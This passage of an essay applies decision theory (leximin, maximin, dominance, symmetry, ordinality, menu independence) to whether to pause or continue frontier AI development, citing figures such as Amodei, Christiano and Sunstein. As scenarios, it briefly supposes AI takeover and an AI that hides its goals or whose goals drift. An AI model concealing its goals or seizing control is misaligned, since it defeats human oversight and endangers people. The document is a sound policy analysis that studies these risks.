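An opponent of pausing can also split the state involving a rival, since the rival might be a reckless company or an authoritarian government. The acts become (3, 3, 0, 0) for building and (0, 0, 2, 2) for pausing, so leximin favours building again. Leximin will favour a pause for an alignment researcher who lists ten kinds of alignment failure and building for a security analyst who lists twenty kinds of rival, even if the two agree completely about what each option would lead to.

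### Strong dominance and separability

Strong dominance is very plausible here, provided the choice can't influence which state occurs. Kollin and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen to show why this condition matters. A donor can pay for malaria nets or for a gift to a critically ill child. Whether or not the world later runs out of resources, the nets do more good, by a margin of 9. But saving lives might increase the population and raise the probability of depletion from 30% to as much as 80%. The expected value of the nets is then between −60 and 15, compared with 6 for the gift, and neither option ranks higher.

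In the AI case too, the states should be facts that the choice can't change, such as whether current alignment methods would work on a much more capable system. If the states are "takeover" and "no takeover", and building brings new medicines sooner in both, then building looks better than pausing in every state, even though it might cause the takeover.

Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build AI. A decision table can represent this by listing each way of building AI as a separate act.

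When the states are described properly, strong dominance can settle choices that maximin leaves open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Suppose a pause with good security gives (2, 2, 0) in the table that includes a state where nothing works, and a pause with poor security gives (2, 1, 0) because thieves use the stolen methods to build unsafe systems. Maximin ranks the two pauses equally because both could end in catastrophe. Strong dominance requires choosing the pause with good security because it is better in one state and worse in none.

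Separability is also plausible if the outcomes really are the same. If humanity can't survive in some state whatever we do, that state gives us no reason to build or to pause. The main objection to separability is that shared outcomes can affect what an act guarantees, but here there is no guarantee to protect, because neither building nor pausing guarantees anything better than a catastrophe.

Separability does not, however, justify setting aside effects just because they are unknown. It covers only states where the chooser knows that the options have equally good outcomes. Kollin and colleagues propose a different principle, called *bracketing*, which sets aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better. They argue that it favours causes with near-term benefits. Bracketing may be reasonable, but it ignores effects that could be enormous, and its rankings can be cyclic. One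 of its two versions also violates statewise dominance. A person who accepts separability because shared outcomes make no difference needs a separate argument for bracketing.

### Symmetry and duplication

Leximin ranks building above pausing in the two-state table, and this result depends heavily on symmetry. Under symmetry, the states "rivals exploit a pause" and "alignment needs time" are interchangeable, so pausing, which gives (0, 2), ties with an act that gives (2, 0). Building gives (3, 0), which is better than (2, 0) by strong dominance, so building ranks above pausing.

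Symmetry is hard to accept if the chooser has any evidence about the states. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Either opinion is a reason to find one state more plausible than the other, and Schwarz would say every real chooser has some such opinion. Symmetry is more plausible between a state where an AI hides its goals and one where its goals change later, if the chooser has no idea which is more likely.

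Sunstein rejects equal probabilities as arbitrary, because having no reason to think one state more likely is not a reason to think them equally likely. This objection doesn't refute symmetry, which maximin satisfies without using probabilities. DiGiovanni comes closer to refuting it, arguing that even if we can't tell whether an action's unknown consequences are good or bad on balance, it doesn't follow that they cancel exactly, and that discovering a new consequence would break the tie. When a commenter replied that we should just update our estimates, DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests updates in several directions, with no clear way to weigh them. On this view, two acts that differ only by a swap of outcomes could be incomparable rather than equally good.

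Symmetry also requires that outcomes can be swapped between states. In a state where nothing works, 0 may be the only possible outcome, in which case Puppe and Schlag's overlap condition fails. In the other table, each option avoids one catastrophe, so good and bad outcomes are possible in both states.

Even where symmetry applies, using it means ignoring a difference between two kinds of pause. When it is possible that neither building nor pausing works, pausing gives (2, 2, 0). When rivals may exploit a pause and there are two kinds of alignment failure, pausing gives (0, 2, 2). Building gives (3, 0, 0) in both tables, so leximin has to treat the two problems alike. But only the second kind of pause can turn a good outcome into a catastrophe. The protective criterion ranks the first kind above building, but not the second.

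*From Cluelessness to Clarity* objects to counting bad scenarios because people can divide one scenario into several by describing it differently. This is in effect the duplication axiom, which leximin violates. The post's example is a patient deciding whether to take medicine. With the medicine, things could go wrong in several ways, such as a longer, more painful and more expensive hospital stay. Without it, the only bad scenario is death. Counting bad scenarios favours refusing the medicine, which is clearly wrong.

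Leximin gets that example right because death is worse than a hospital stay and leximin uses counting only to break ties. But the post finds such a tie between building and pausing AI, so its objection does apply to leximin for that choice.

Duplication is plausible for the split between hidden and changing goals, since building fails and pausing succeeds in both cases. The axiom doesn't apply to distinctions that affect the outcomes. If a pause would allow time to solve the problem of hidden goals but not that of changing goals, pausing gives (0, 2, 0), and the split adds information about what a pause achieves.

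A defender of counting might reply that having more ways to fail makes failure more likely. An engineer who finds ten separate faults in a rocket should worry more than one who finds a single fault. That is a good reason to count, but a completely ignorant chooser can't use it, because it treats the faults as evidence about probabilities. Someone who does use it should ask how likely each kind of failure is, instead of weighting them all equally.

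Gustafsson's theorem shows that duplication conflicts with four other plausible axioms, so keeping it means giving up at least one of them. The protective criterion lets ties be intransitive, and it leaves building and pausing tied whenever each could cause its own catastrophe. That may disappoint someone who has to advise a government, but it may also be the honest answer if the only alternative is to count states.

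### Continuity and ordinality

The argument for pausing when catastrophe may be unavoidable depends on that catastrophe being exactly as bad with a pause as without one. The argument fails if pausing makes the catastrophe even slightly worse, for example because developers release all their accumulated work at once.

| Outcome of pausing if nothing works | Leximin | Protective criterion | Maximin |
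|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 0 | Pause | Pause | Tie |
| −0.001 | Build | Build | Build |

Leximin and the protective criterion choose building however small the extra harm is, but choose pausing if the harm disappears. This violation of continuity matters in practice because nobody can measure the badness of two global catastrophes to three decimal places. Maximin satisfies continuity but is no safer against such measurement errors.

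One response is to put every permanent catastrophe in the same grade, so that small differences disappear. But Maskin's theorem for leximin needs weak duplication when there are so few grades, and the grades may hide important differences. For example, human extinction and survival under AI control could both count as permanent catastrophes, although most people would not be indifferent between them.

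Ordinality is harder to defend. Sunstein compares an option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5 to one with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin chooses the first, but Sunstein thinks the choice should depend on what the numbers mean. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large, the second option is attractive. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more appealing.

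In the table where nothing may work, ordinality requires the same choice however much a pause lowers the value of the outcomes, as long as their order stays the same. If leximin chooses a pause that gives (2, 2, 0), it must also choose one that gives (0.01, 0.01, 0). A reasonable person could support the first pause, which might be a delay of a few months, and oppose the second, which might leave humanity barely better off than after a permanent catastrophe.

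The benefits lost to delay are central to the debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that medicine later learned to cure. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. An axiom that doesn't account for the size of these losses leaves out much of what people disagree about.

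A defender of ordinality can reply that it isn't obvious how to compare human extinction with a ten-year delay in curing cancer. Sunstein accepts that such comparisons sometimes fail, but thinks regulators can usually say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. For a short pause, at least, most people could say that the loss from a permanent catastrophe is greater than the loss from delay. That judgment uses differences between outcomes, though it doesn't require exact numbers.

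### Convexity and weak pessimism

Convexity requires the chooser to value mixtures of building and pausing, meaning lotteries over the two policies. A half-measure such as pausing half of the companies isn't a mixture in this sense, because its outcomes need not be halfway between those of building and pausing. It could lead to catastrophe in either state.

Suppose a government facing the two-state table builds with probability 40% and pauses with probability 60%. If rivals would exploit a pause, the expected utility is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If alignment needs time, it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Maximin, leximin and the protective criterion all rank this lottery above either policy alone, because its worst expected utility is 1.2 and the worst utility of each policy is 0.

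Few people would want a government to decide the matter this way. The lottery leaves a 60% chance of catastrophe if rivals would exploit a pause and a 40% chance if alignment needs time, and the catastrophe would be just as bad. After the draw, the government follows one of the original policies. Someone can defend the lottery as a hedge only by judging it before the draw.

The lottery does not hedge in this way in the table that includes a state where nothing works. Any chance of building lowers the expected utility if alignment needs time, and no lottery improves the outcome if nothing works. Leximin and the protective criterion therefore rank a definite pause first.

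Weak pessimism is much easier to accept, because it requires only one cautious choice. Anyone but an extreme optimist would take a sure 2.9 over an option that could give either 3 or a permanent catastrophe, at least if they had no idea how likely the catastrophe was.

But with ordinality, the chooser must also take (0.01, 0.02) over (0, 3), giving up almost all the benefits of AI for a tiny improvement in the worst outcome. Sunstein shows how the same attitude could ruin a society that faced many risks. The society might spend so much on removing one possible catastrophe of unknown probability that it had nothing left to prevent very serious harms with a 90% chance of occurring.

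Sunstein still supports strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including those from AI, when the probabilities are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one worst case is much worse than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution doesn't require giving up too much. This position accepts weak pessimism and rejects ordinality. It is probably closer than leximin to what most cautious people believe about AI, although it doesn't always give a definite ranking.

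### Adding a short wait

There are other options besides building and pausing. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

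Menu independence requires that adding this option leave the ranking of building and pausing unchanged. The axiom is plausible if the new option changes nothing else, but a new option can affect the outcomes of the existing ones. A law requiring a short wait might weaken support for a longer pause, or show that rivals are willing to cooperate, which would make a pause safer. The chooser then faces a different table of outcomes, so a change in the ranking wouldn't violate menu independence.

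Even if all the outcomes stay the same, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days to the menu creates a subtler problem, because whether the wait helps depends on how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. When the only options are building and pausing, the chooser can ignore how much time alignment needs, because a long pause gives 2 either way. Once the short wait is available, the chooser has to distinguish the case where it helps from the case where it doesn't.

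| | Rivals exploit a pause | Alignment needs two months | Alignment needs years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

The two-month wait gives rivals a little time to catch up, solves the alignment problem if two months are enough, and fails if the problem needs years. Leximin ranks the wait first, pausing second and building last. Before the wait was an option, the chooser had no need to separate the cases where two months are enough from those where alignment needs years, and leximin ranked building above pausing. Adding the wait therefore reverses the ranking of building and pausing, although their outcomes have not changed.

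Maximin ties all three options, because each could end in catastrophe. The protective criterion ranks the wait above building, because the two options differ only in the first two states, where building could give 0 and the wait gives at least 2. It still ties pausing with both building and the wait. Minimax regret ranks the wait first and keeps building above pausing. Only leximin and the Laplace rule reverse the ranking of building and pausing, because they count the new state.

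Gustafsson avoids the reversal by drawing every distinction that some possible option would make relevant, even if nobody has proposed that option. The chooser would then separate the two lengths of time from the start, and leximin would rank pausing above building on both menus. But the chooser could also wait 30 days or six months, and each length adds one distinction about how long alignment takes and another about how quickly rivals can catch up. The distinctions about alignment favour pausing and those about rivals favour building, so whether leximin ranks pausing above building depends on how many of each the chooser draws.
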